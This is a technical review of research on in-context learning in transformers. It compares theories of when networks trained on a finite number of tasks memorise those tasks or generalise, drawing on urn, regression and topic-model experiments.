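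Feder and Urbanke found that transformers closely matched the Bayesian predictor even where that predictor fails. Each of the 64 symbols in their training sequences stood for a pair of values that changed independently. In the test, they shuffled which symbol stood for which pair, so the values no longer changed independently. A predictor whose prior assumes independence cannot recover from this, however long the sequence. In one version of the test, the theoretical value of its permanent extra loss was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor had an extra loss of 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. The experiment shows that a network can inherit the limits of its prior. But because these transformers saw new tasks throughout training, it does not show that a network will adopt a finite list of tasks as that prior.

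When the transformer is trained on only eight tasks, the evidence from new tasks is mixed. When Aswadi and colleagues supplied draws from a new urn, the transformer's posterior matched the memorising one. When they supplied examples from a new regression task, the posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising one. They could not tell whether the network departed from both or their method had failed.

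### A solvable model of topics and documents

The optimality argument doesn't establish how much data a network needs to reach the memorising predictor, or how the network behaves before then. Cagnetta and Christensen work out both for the urn problem, which they describe in terms of text. The vocabulary has $K$ tokens. A *topic* is a set of $K$ probabilities, one for each token, and the $D$ topics are drawn uniformly at random from all possible sets of probabilities. Each of the $N$ documents in the training corpus contains $T$ tokens drawn independently from a single topic. Each topic is a task, so $D$ measures task diversity.

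Suppose a document has $t$ tokens so far, and $C_a$ of them are token $a$. The specialised predictor, their name for the memorising predictor, knows the probabilities $p_z(a)$ for every topic $z$ and averages them:

$$q(a) = \sum_{z=1}^{D} \gamma_z\, p_z(a), \qquad \gamma_z = \frac{\prod_b p_z(b)^{C_b}}{\sum_{y=1}^{D}\prod_b p_y(b)^{C_b}} .$$

For a document on a new topic, the best predictor is the add-one rule from the urn problem:

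$$r(a) = \frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}.$$

The add-one rule makes no reference to the training topics. It treats documents on old and new topics in the same way.

One experiment used a vocabulary of 32 tokens, 512 topics and documents of 128 tokens. The specialised predictor typically needs only six or seven tokens to identify the topic, whereas the add-one rule has to estimate 31 independent probabilities from the document alone. Loss is measured in *nats*, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The formulas give each predictor's extra loss over a whole document, compared with a predictor that is given the topic. This extra loss is at most $\log 512$, or 6.2 nats, for the specialised predictor and about 22 nats for the add-one rule. Specialising therefore reduces loss on the training topics by about 0.13 nats per token.

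### Parameters over data

To specialise, a network must first estimate the topics from the corpus. Suppose every training document came with a label naming its topic. Each topic would then have about $N/D$ documents, or $NT/D$ tokens. Putting that number of tokens into the earlier formula for the add-one rule's excess loss gives

$$\text{excess loss per token} \approx \frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

Each topic's $K$ probabilities must add up to one, so $K-1$ of them are free, and the $D$ topics have $D(K-1)$ parameters in total. The corpus has $NT$ tokens. The excess loss is half the ratio of parameters to tokens.

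The actual documents have no labels, but Cagnetta and Christensen prove that the formula still holds for large corpora. For an ideal Bayesian learner that knows $K$ and $D$ but not the topics, the excess loss on one more document equals the information that the document adds about the topics. The total information in $N$ documents grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}D(K-1)\log N$, so one more document adds about $D(K-1)/(2N)$. Dividing by the $T$ tokens in the document gives the same formula. No method can do better from the same corpus, on average over possible sets of topics.

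With 32 tokens and 512 topics, there are $DK = 16{,}384$ probabilities to learn, ignoring the small difference between $K$ and $K-1$. A corpus of $N$ documents has $128N$ tokens, or $N/128$ tokens per parameter.

| Documents | Tokens per parameter | Excess loss, nats per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,280 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 12,800 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

With 12,800 documents, imperfect knowledge of the topics adds only about 0.005 nats per token to the loss, far less than the 0.13 nats that specialising removes. With 128 documents, or one token per parameter, the formula would give 0.48 nats, which is more than the 0.41 nats between uniform guessing and knowing the topic exactly. The formula isn't accurate for such a small corpus, but the comparison shows why a network can't gain much by specialising before the corpus reaches that size.

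### When the general rule comes first

The add-one rule is much simpler to learn. Cagnetta and Christensen suppose that a network has to find it among all linear maps from $K$ counts to $K$ predictions. Such a map has about $K^2$ parameters, however many topics there are, so estimating it from the corpus costs about $K^2/(2NT)$ nats per token. Learning the rule pays off once this cost falls below $G$, the rule's average gain over uniform guessing. That requires about

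$$N_{\text{general}} = \frac{K^2}{2TG}$$

documents. Specialisation begins at about one token per parameter, which requires

$$N_{\text{special}} = \frac{DK}{T}$$

documents. The general rule comes first if $N_{\text{general}}$ is smaller than $N_{\text{special}}$, which simplifies to

$$D > \frac{K}{2G}.$$

For 32 tokens and documents of length 128, $G$ is about 0.23 nats. The add-one rule becomes learnable at about 17 documents, and the dividing line is about 69 topics. With 512 topics, specialisation begins at about 128 documents, so for a while the network should treat old and new topics alike. With 32 topics, specialisation begins at about 8 documents, before the add-one rule becomes learnable. These are rough scales, and Cagnetta and Christensen claim a clear general phase only when $D$ is much larger than $K/(2G)$.

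In this theory, adding topics lengthens the general phase in proportion but does not make it permanent, because the network still specialises if the corpus is large enough. Raventós and colleagues disagree on this point.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* finds the same order of events in regression. It studies kernel regression, which predicts by comparing each input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. As the number of training sequences grows, the method first learns the average of the training tasks, then comes close to ridge regression, and finally learns finer details that pull its predictions towards the nearest training task. Ridge regression here is approximately a simplified version of the memorising predictor, so a learner that generalises has not finished fitting its training data.

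### How transformers compared with the theory

Cagnetta and Christensen tested their predictions on transformers with a single block, made up of one attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and one small feed-forward network. They trained with repeated passes over a fixed corpus, and varied the vocabulary, number of topics, document length and corpus size between experiments. For each combination, they searched for the best network size, learning rate and other settings, then averaged the results of four runs with different topics.

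The loss on the training topics fell at very different corpus sizes for twelve combinations of $K$ and $D$. When plotted against tokens per parameter, all twelve curves coincided, and the excess loss was inversely proportional to tokens per parameter, as predicted. Loss on new topics initially fell too, then rose steeply at around one token per parameter. The predictions had no adjustable constants that could have been fitted to these results.

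The early scale also matched. The loss on new topics began to fall at a corpus size that didn't depend on $D$, and dividing the number of documents by $K^2/G$ lined up the curves for different vocabularies. This comparison used each network at the point in training when it did best on new topics. The result therefore shows when the general rule became learnable, but stopping training at the best score on familiar topics would not always have produced that rule.

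With a vocabulary of 64 tokens and 32 training topics, the transformer matched the specialised predictor on the training topics but did worse than uniform guessing on new ones. With 8,192 training topics, its loss matched the add-one rule's on both training and new topics.

The transformers also used data efficiently. A classical way to recover topics is to analyse how often pairs or larger groups of tokens occur together. Cagnetta and Christensen estimate that doubling the number of topics, with the vocabulary fixed, quadruples the data this method needs but only doubles the data an ideal Bayesian learner needs. The transformers' data needs grew at the same rate as the ideal learner's.

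Cagnetta and Christensen have good reason to object to the word "memorising", because a corpus of 12,800 documents contains about 1.6 million tokens, but the specialised predictor keeps only 16,384 probabilities. They take the word "specialised" from research on "student" networks that learn from the outputs of a "teacher" network. The student's units specialise by aligning with the teacher's.

### How far the result extends

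The model leaves out most of what makes text difficult. Each document has exactly one topic, and its tokens are independent given that topic, so a predictor needs only their counts, not their order. The ideal learner is also given the number of topics, how a topic generates a document, and the distribution the topics came from. A developer training a language model on internet text knows none of this, and there may be no fixed list of tasks to discover. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to break down when the training data do not come from a stable family of sources.

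The two scales also have different theoretical support. The formula for specialisation rests on a proof about the best possible learner. The argument for the early scale assumes a learner that fits a linear map, and Cagnetta and Christensen say they have not proved that it applies to a transformer. Their evidence that it does is experimental.

Those experiments used only one-block networks, and the best settings found in the search had wider networks when there were more topics. They therefore show what happens when a network has room to store every task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied two-layer transformers of fixed size trained on Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. It found evidence that above a certain number of chains, the network could no longer store them reliably and kept the general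 rule.

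## Second view: with enough tasks, it learns the distribution they came from

The general rule that Gibson and colleagues saw in their Markov-chain networks had appeared earlier in regression. In a 2023 paper whose experiments shaped the later debate, Raventós and colleagues reported that a transformer trained on enough regression tasks behaves like ridge regression rather than the memorising predictor.

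### A threshold in the number of tasks

The main network, called *base*, learned the 8-weight regression tasks described earlier. It had 8 layers and a width of 128, meaning it represented each input position with 128 numbers. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. With 32,768 training tasks, each task appeared in about 3,900 sequences.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely matched the memorising predictor's. It was as low as possible on the training tasks and much higher than ridge regression's on new ones. With more tasks, the network's error moved towards ridge regression's on both. The network became more accurate on new tasks and somewhat less accurate on the training tasks, which were the only ones that affected its training loss.

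This change was gradual. Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by keeping the number of tasks fixed and increasing the number of sequences per task, doubling and then quadrupling the batch size. Between $2^{10}$ (1,024) and $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, extra data moved the network's predictions away from ridge. The direction reversed somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks. Above that point, extra data moved the predictions closer to ridge, on both training tasks and new tasks. One would instead expect extra data to bring the network closer to the memorising predictor, however many tasks there are, because that predictor has the lowest training loss.

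The task-diversity threshold is the point at which this reversal occurs. Doubling the number of training steps put the threshold in the same place as doubling the batch size. When the experimenters changed both but kept the total number of sequences constant, the final behaviour stayed the same, so it depends on the amount of data per task.

A list of 32,768 tasks covers the space of possible tasks thinly. An 8-dimensional grid with that many points would have fewer than four values for each hidden weight. Even with this many tasks, the memorising predictor did significantly worse than ridge on new tasks, so the network's success isn't due to the two predictors being nearly identical.

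Raventós and colleagues found that extra data per task pushes networks in opposite directions on the two sides of the threshold. They extrapolated from a few doublings that the gradual change would become a sudden jump with unlimited data per task. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced the shift in every condition they tried, with both urn and regression tasks. Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from Bayesian prediction for the training tasks, although ridge regression is Bayesian under the Gaussian prior.

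### Unfinished training or a different solution

Networks below the threshold approached ridge early in training, then moved away towards the memorising predictor. A supporter of the first view could object that a network above the threshold might be on the same path and not yet have reached its turning point. If so, extra data would bring it closer to ridge for a while, then move it away again.

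Raventós and colleagues tested this on small networks with 4 layers and a width of 64, whose threshold lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. They recorded the step at which each network came closest to ridge. For up to $2^{10}$ tasks, this step grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the tasks delayed it by about 39%. They then extended training to 2 million steps, or about a billion sequences. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the networks were still approaching ridge at the end, after the step at which the formula predicts they would be closest. Above the threshold, their learning curves resembled that of a network that received a new task with every sequence. The threshold did not move, even with eight times the original data.

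These results are evidence against a turning point whose delay grows at a steady rate with the number of tasks. They can't show that the turning point never comes, because the delay might grow faster and faster as the number of tasks rises. Gibson and colleagues later found evidence of this pattern with Markov chains, where the delay grew steeply as the number of chains neared a critical value. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their training time was finite and that the learning rate in their long runs fell to zero, so later steps changed the weights less.

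They also compared the networks' weights. They trained small networks with the same starting weights, inputs and noise but different tasks, then averaged the weights of two networks and measured the loss of the result. The average often works about as well as either network if both have found versions of the same solution, and usually does much worse if they have found different ones. When one network had trained on a finite list of tasks and the other on unlimited tasks, the average did much worse for lists shorter than about $2^{13}$ tasks and only slightly worse for longer ones. Networks trained on long lists therefore seem to reach the same kind of solution as networks that never see a task twice.

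### Ruling out simpler explanations

A network might also handle new tasks because it has stored the training tasks imprecisely, which would fill some of the gaps between them. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorising predictor's prior with a small Gaussian, much as Denuit and Lambert had used gamma curves in their insurance prior. They chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, an advantage the network didn't have. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the network still outperformed this smoothed predictor.

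Another test used tasks that lay between two training tasks. The midpoint of two random vectors is usually shorter than either, so the experimenters rescaled each intermediate vector to the average length of the two training vectors. The network trained on $2^5$ tasks did as badly at the midpoint as the memorising predictor. With $2^{10}$ tasks it beat the memorising predictor there but did not match ridge, and with $2^{15}$ tasks it matched ridge even at the midpoint.

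Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network might instead have a built-in preference for ridge regression, whatever distribution the tasks come from. They drew the hidden weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge is not the best predictor for such tasks, so they compared against a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. They conclude that above this threshold, networks learn the best predictor for the distribution the tasks came from. The evidence covers only two distributions, both symmetric and centred on zero.

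Maximum likelihood alone would favour the list of training tasks here, so something else must favour a smoother prior. Raventós and colleagues suggest *implicit regularisation*, a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others for reasons other than the loss. They don't identify its source, but their experiments with other training settings and network sizes offer some clues.

### What moves the threshold

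*Weight decay* is an explicit form of regularisation that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Increasing it over three orders of magnitude steadily lowered the threshold, so networks learned the general solution from fewer tasks. However, it also made the predictions of networks above the threshold less accurate and further from ridge.

The size of the network and the dimension of the problem also matter. To compare dimensions, Raventós and colleagues used a larger network and allowed twice as many examples as hidden weights. They also raised the noise with the dimension to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

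| Network | Hidden weights per task | Threshold, number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small: 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ |
| Base: 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ |
| Large: 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | about $2^{14}$ |
| Large | 16 | about $2^{15}$ |
| Large | 32 | about $2^{16}$ |

If networks generalise only because they run out of room to store tasks, bigger networks should have higher thresholds. As this explanation predicts, the base network has about eight times as many weights as the small one (a transformer of this kind has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights), and its threshold is about eight times as high. Making the small network deeper or wider also raised its threshold. But widening the base network made no difference, and the large network had no higher threshold than the base one on the same 8-dimensional problem, despite having about six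 times as many weights. The large network trained with a lower learning rate, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, lack of room seems to explain the threshold only in small networks.

The threshold doubled each time the dimension doubled, staying at about 2,000 tasks per hidden weight. Three values of the dimension are too few to establish a law, but the threshold grew far more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially. With $2^{20}$ tasks, about a million, the large network stayed close to ridge in every dimension tested. The memorising predictor moved further from ridge as the dimension rose.

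Below the threshold, collecting more sequences from the same tasks made networks worse at new tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that good in-context learning requires data with more tasks, not just more data. They add that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or count them.

### An exact theory for linear attention

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) set out to explain these results with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model has one layer of *linear attention* and no feed-forward layer. Attention in an ordinary transformer compares positions in the input, takes the exponential of each resulting score, and rescales the results to add up to one. Linear attention skips the last two steps.

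Suppose each input entry has variance 1 and the prompt contains $\ell$ examples. Apart from one minor term, the model's prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$\hat y = x^\top A\,v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i .$$

The vector $v$ is a rough estimate of the hidden weights $w$, because the average of $x x^\top$ is close to the identity matrix. The matrix $A$ corrects this estimate before the model uses it. Training adjusts only $A$, which is the same for every task. With $d$ hidden weights, $A$ has $d^2$ entries. The prediction is linear in these entries, so training the model is itself a ridge regression with an exact solution.

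That solution also appears as a special case of a more general model in work by Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*. If the task vectors have length 1 and training sequences are plentiful, then in high dimensions it is approximately

$$A = R\left(R + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{\ell} I\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w^{(i)} w^{(i)\top},$$

where $M$ is the number of training tasks and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The matrix $R$ summarises how large the training vectors are in each direction. With long prompts, the term containing $\ell$ almost disappears. $A$ then leaves the estimate unchanged in every direction that the training tasks cover and sets it to zero in every direction they miss.

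For example, suppose each task has two hidden weights and the only training task is (1, 0). Given a long prompt from the new task (0.6, 0.8), the model estimates (0.6, 0), because the second weight was always zero in training. If training also includes the task (0, 1), the model correctly estimates (0.6, 0.8). The memorising predictor would instead estimate (0, 1), the nearer of the two training tasks.

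In $d$ dimensions, $M$ random tasks cover only $M$ directions while $M$ is less than $d$. On average, a share $1 - M/d$ of a new task's squared length lies in the directions they miss. Once $M$ reaches $d$, the training tasks cover every direction. Lu and colleagues measured generalisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For very long prompts and very large training sets, they derived

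$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} C\,(1 - M/d) & \text{if } M < d, \\ 0 & \text{if } M > d, \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is 1 without noise and larger with noise. With shorter prompts, the gap doesn't vanish at $M = d$, but for large $M$ it shrinks in proportion to $d/M$. The memorising predictor's gap shrinks far more slowly. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, and simulations in about 100 dimensions agreed with the results.

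The theory fits the finding that the threshold grows in proportion to the dimension, but it doesn't explain how high the threshold is. It puts the transition for 8 hidden weights at 8 tasks, and the base network's came at more than 16,000. These are different events, since the linear model's transition comes when the tasks cover every direction, and Raventós and colleagues' threshold comes when extra data stops moving a network towards memorising.

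Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer transformers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap approached zero at somewhat fewer tasks than dimensions. These networks were smaller than the base network and trained on far less data. In 40 dimensions, for instance, they were trained repeatedly on about 16,000 sequences, which may have been too few to learn the individual tasks.

Other networks may not show the linear model's sharp transitions. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) develops a related theory of linear attention for tasks that share a common structure. When its experiments replaced linear attention with a single layer of ordinary attention, the general trends remained but no sharp transition appeared.

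### Why linear attention cannot specialise later

The formula for $A$ depends on the training tasks only through $R$, so two lists of tasks with the same $R$ produce the same predictor. For example, the four tasks (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same $R$ as tasks spread evenly around the unit circle. Linear attention therefore makes the same predictions in both cases, however much data it receives, whereas a memorising predictor would make very different ones.

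More training brings $A$ closer to the formula but not to the memorising predictor, because multiplying $v$ by a fixed matrix can't reproduce that predictor's exponential weights. Below the transition, the model retains only the set of directions the tasks cover, though Lu and colleagues describe it as tending towards memorisation.

In empirical Bayes terms, linear attention estimates the average size and direction of the tasks and ignores finer details of the prior, much like a statistician who assumes a Gaussian prior and estimates only its covariance. This restriction is why the model generalises from so few tasks. It also means the theory can't settle the dispute between the first two views, which concerns networks that can learn either predictor. Gibson and colleagues found that their transformers used separate internal mechanisms for memorising and generalising, and that the lower of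 their two thresholds depended on which mechanism developed faster.

The theory extends to less uniform tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) lets tasks vary more in some directions than in others, and controls this variation separately from the number of tasks. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the number of distinct tasks is still the measure of diversity that theorists understand better.

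### Fixed features and learned features

Gu and colleagues show how the balance changes when linear attention has more features. In their tasks, the output is always the same curve applied to $w^\top x$, and only $w$ changes from task to task. They compare two models that handle the curve differently.

The *kernel learner* expands each input into a fixed list of features, including squares and products of the input's entries, and then applies linear attention to them. The *feature learner* applies linear attention to the original input and then passes the result through a curve learned from data. In the main experiment, $w$ had 32 entries, and the kernel learner expanded each input into 559 features. Both models trained on the same 24 tasks. Always guessing the average output would give an error of 1.

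| Training sequences | Model | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36,864 | Feature learner | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel learner | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

The kernel learner needs more data because its attention matrix has about 312,000 (559²) entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner. With enough data it becomes the better model on the training tasks, but its error on new tasks hardly improves. In theory, unlimited data from the same 24 tasks would lower its training-task error to 0.023 and leave its new-task error at 0.671. The feature learner's errors would be 0.035 on the training tasks and 0.357 on new ones.

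Much of this difference arises because the feature learner needs at least 32 tasks to cover every direction it uses, while the kernel learner needs at least 559. The kernel learner's solution also depends on averages of products of up to four hidden weights, whereas $R$ contains only products of two. The kernel learner can therefore fit finer details of a short list of tasks, even though its attention is linear.

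Adding tasks removes that advantage. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with long prompts, no noise and unlimited training data, the kernel learner beats the feature learner on the training tasks only when there are fewer than 5/3 tasks per dimension. In 24 dimensions that is 40 tasks, and in their experiments the feature learner overtook the kernel learner between 24 and 48 tasks. As the number of tasks rose further, the kernel learner improved on new tasks and became less accurate on its training tasks.

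## Third view: it trades simplicity against fit

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the implicit regularisation Raventós and colleagues suspected is a bias towards simple strategies. The ridge formula takes far less information to specify than a list of thousands of tasks. A training process that favours simplicity could therefore produce a network that uses the ridge formula, even though the list gives a lower training loss.

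Their method comes from *rational analysis*, an approach in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem, given the learner's limitations. They ask how an ideal learner would choose between the two predictors if it favoured simple strategies and used its data imperfectly.

### The weights on the two predictors

The model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs:

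$$\hat y = p\,\hat y_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,\hat y_{\text{gen}} .$$

The weight $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor after training. Bayes' rule therefore applies at two levels, which is why the model is called *hierarchical*. Each predictor uses the rule to weigh tasks within a sequence, and training uses it to weigh the predictors. The weight depends on the log-odds $\eta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

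$$\eta = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \Delta K, \qquad \Delta K = \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the networks. The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta$ is 0. The memorising predictor has 95% of the weight when $\eta$ is 3 and 5% when $\eta$ is −3.

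The first term measures fit. $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. It is positive because memorising is optimal on those tasks, and it shrinks as tasks are added and the predictors become more alike. An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to $N$, but networks learn less from each step as training goes on. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The sum over all steps then grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, and they use it as the effective amount of data. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many steps provide twice as much evidence.

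The second term measures complexity. $K$ is a predictor's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Before training, each predictor has a probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, so predictors that need longer programs start out less likely. The memorising program must contain the task list, so it gets longer with every task, while the generalising program stays the same length.

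### Why there is both a threshold and a later switch

Training increases the fit term but leaves the complexity term unchanged. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Suppose that for a short list of tasks, the loss gap $\Delta L$ is 1 and the complexity gap $\Delta K$ is 10, and that for a longer list, $\Delta L$ is 0.5 and $\Delta K$ is 20.

| Training steps | Weight on memorising, short list | Weight on memorising, longer list |
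| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 0.7% | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 50% | about 0 |
| 22,500 | 99.3% | about 0 |
| 100,000 | about 100% | 1.5% |
| 160,000 | about 100% | 50% |
| 250,000 | about 100% | 99.3% |

With either list, the network generalises first and memorises later. But an experimenter who stopped every run at 100,000 steps would see memorising with the short list and generalising with the longer one, and would conclude that a task-diversity threshold lay between them. In this model, the threshold depends on the length of training. That is hard to reconcile with the long runs of Raventós and colleagues, in which eight times the data did not move the threshold, unless the switching time in their setup rises very steeply as the list grows.

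The switch comes when $\eta = 0$, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

With the longer list, the fraction is four times as large and the switch takes sixteen times as long. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors make almost the same predictions, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the switching time can grow without limit.

### Tests in three settings

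Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on urns, linear regression and a classification problem. In the classification problem, each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. A sequence shows noisy copies of several items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of them, and the network must predict its label. The memorising predictor ignores the earlier items in the sequence and compares the last item with all the items from training. The generalising predictor copies labels from similar items in the sequence, so it also works for items that never appeared in training.

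The networks were small transformers trained for 100,000 steps on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. The results form 72 *maps*, one for each combination of sequence length, task dimension and network width. Each map covers eleven networks, trained on different numbers of tasks, at many points in training. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to 80% of the points on each map and tested the fit on the rest. An earlier method fitted a separate weight at every point, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of the maps.

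They compared the model with the networks' predictions and, separately, with the networks' *relative distance*, which runs from 0 for a network that behaves like the generalising predictor to 1 for one that behaves like the memorising predictor.

| Setting | Average match with the networks' predictions | Correlation of $p$ with relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
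| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

The last column is the more informative test. With many tasks, the two predictors give similar answers, so almost any weighted average of them would match the network. The relative distance still separates the two predictors, and the fitting procedure did not use it.

Both exponents were necessary. Without $\beta$ the penalty for complexity was far too steep, and without $\alpha$ the model switched to memorising much too early. The one remaining mismatch was that $p$ levelled off well below 1 in some networks, although according to the formula it should eventually approach 1 whenever memorising has a lower loss. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs, but a small change to the training schedule could undo the improvement.

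### Predictions about timing, abruptness and width

The formula predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the switching time. To test this on urns, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million steps for 512. The switching time did grow faster than the number of tasks, and the last two switches came even later than predicted. By contrast, in Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, the scale at which specialisation begins is proportional to the number of topics, although they count documents in a corpus rather than training steps.

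The formula also predicts that behaviour changes fastest near the boundary where the predictors have equal weight. The networks' relative distance followed this pattern.

Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more. The model matches this result with a $\beta$ that falls exponentially with width, as though larger networks had a weaker penalty on complexity. But $\beta$ is a fitted constant, and the formula doesn't determine how it depends on width, so this result supports the model less strongly than the timing of the switch does.

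### Complexity as a property of the loss landscape

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain the same switch with *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. They measure complexity from the network's weights rather than from a program.

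If the loss stays low when the weights change in many directions, many nearby settings implement almost the same solution, and a Bayesian learner gives that region of weights more probability. The *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, measures this freedom to vary the weights and acts as a count of effective parameters. For example, if a network's output depends on two weights only through their product, they usually count as one effective parameter.

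For a region around a solution with average loss $\ell$, the theory gives

$$-\log(\text{probability of the region}) \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n + \text{constant},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. A simple solution has the advantage until $n\,\Delta\ell$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda \log n$, so the charge for complexity grows slowly with the data instead of staying fixed. The two theories therefore predict different delays. Halving the loss gap and doubling the complexity gap delays the switch by a little more than four times here, compared with sixteen times in the earlier example.

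Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression tasks with 8 hidden weights. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, and networks trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge before turning towards memorising, while those trained on very few tasks went straight to memorising.

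To estimate $\lambda$, the experimenters made small random changes to the trained weights and measured how much the loss rose. In the memorising networks, $\lambda$ increased with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge at about the number where networks began to take the detour. With fewer tasks, memorising was both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the theory predicts no detour.

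The evidence is qualitative. No network memorised the longest lists, so $\lambda$ could not be estimated for that solution. The estimates also unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the memorising predictor. Carroll and colleagues add that the theory describes Bayesian learning, while networks learn by repeated small adjustments to their weights, and the principle governing this process is still unknown.

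### Next-token training and Occam's razor

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) connects in-context learning with data compression. Suppose a sender transmits a sequence one item at a time, and sender and receiver use the same network to predict the next item. If the network gave an item probability $q$, sending it takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. The message's length is the sum of the next-token losses, so training to reduce those losses also shortens the message. A short message requires good predictions after only a few items, which favours simple explanations of the sequence.

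For comparison, Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks to predict outputs that had already appeared in the context. Given a few noisy points from a straight line, these networks fitted needlessly complicated curves, while networks trained to predict the next output stayed closer to the line. With long contexts, both kinds did equally well.

This result concerns the simplicity of what a network infers from one sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues study the simplicity of the network's whole strategy, which the next-token loss doesn't measure. On a fixed list of tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest loss, so the loss alone can't explain why a network would learn ridge regression.

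Elmoznino and colleagues note that a full description of the data must also include the learner. Adding the learner's length gives the simplest version of the third view, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Storing the task list takes extra bits once but saves a few bits on each sequence, so with enough sequences it makes the total description shorter.

The NPMLE, which Wurgaft and colleagues do not discuss, shows what happens when complexity is not penalized. In Walhin and Paris's motor-insurance data, it consists of three points, and its log-likelihood is only 0.13 higher than that of a smooth curve. The curve has three parameters, while the points need five: three claim rates and two probabilities. A common statistical penalty subtracts $\tfrac12 \log n$ from the log-likelihood for each parameter. With 119,853 policies, the two extra parameters lower the score by about 11.7, far more than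 the 0.13 gain, so the smooth curve scores higher. By analogy, a bias towards simplicity in training could give a network a smooth prior where maximum likelihood would give a list. In the regression experiments, however, the tasks really do come from a list, so the list's advantage in fit grows with every sequence and eventually outweighs any fixed penalty.

### Is the generalising network Bayesian?

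Raventós and colleagues called their networks above the threshold non-Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge can be the right choice, even when the list fits better, for a learner that starts with a strong bias towards simplicity and makes limited use of its data. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under those two assumptions.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits a network's error into its distance from the best Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that remains about the task. That distance is defined only for a specified distribution of tasks, so whether a network that performs ridge regression counts as Bayesian depends on the distribution chosen.

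Carroll and colleagues suggest that "non-Bayesian" may describe the training better than the predictions. In their theory, if the list of tasks is finite, a Bayesian learner with enough data abandons ridge. A network that never abandons ridge may still make Bayesian predictions from its context, but its training has not followed Bayes' rule.

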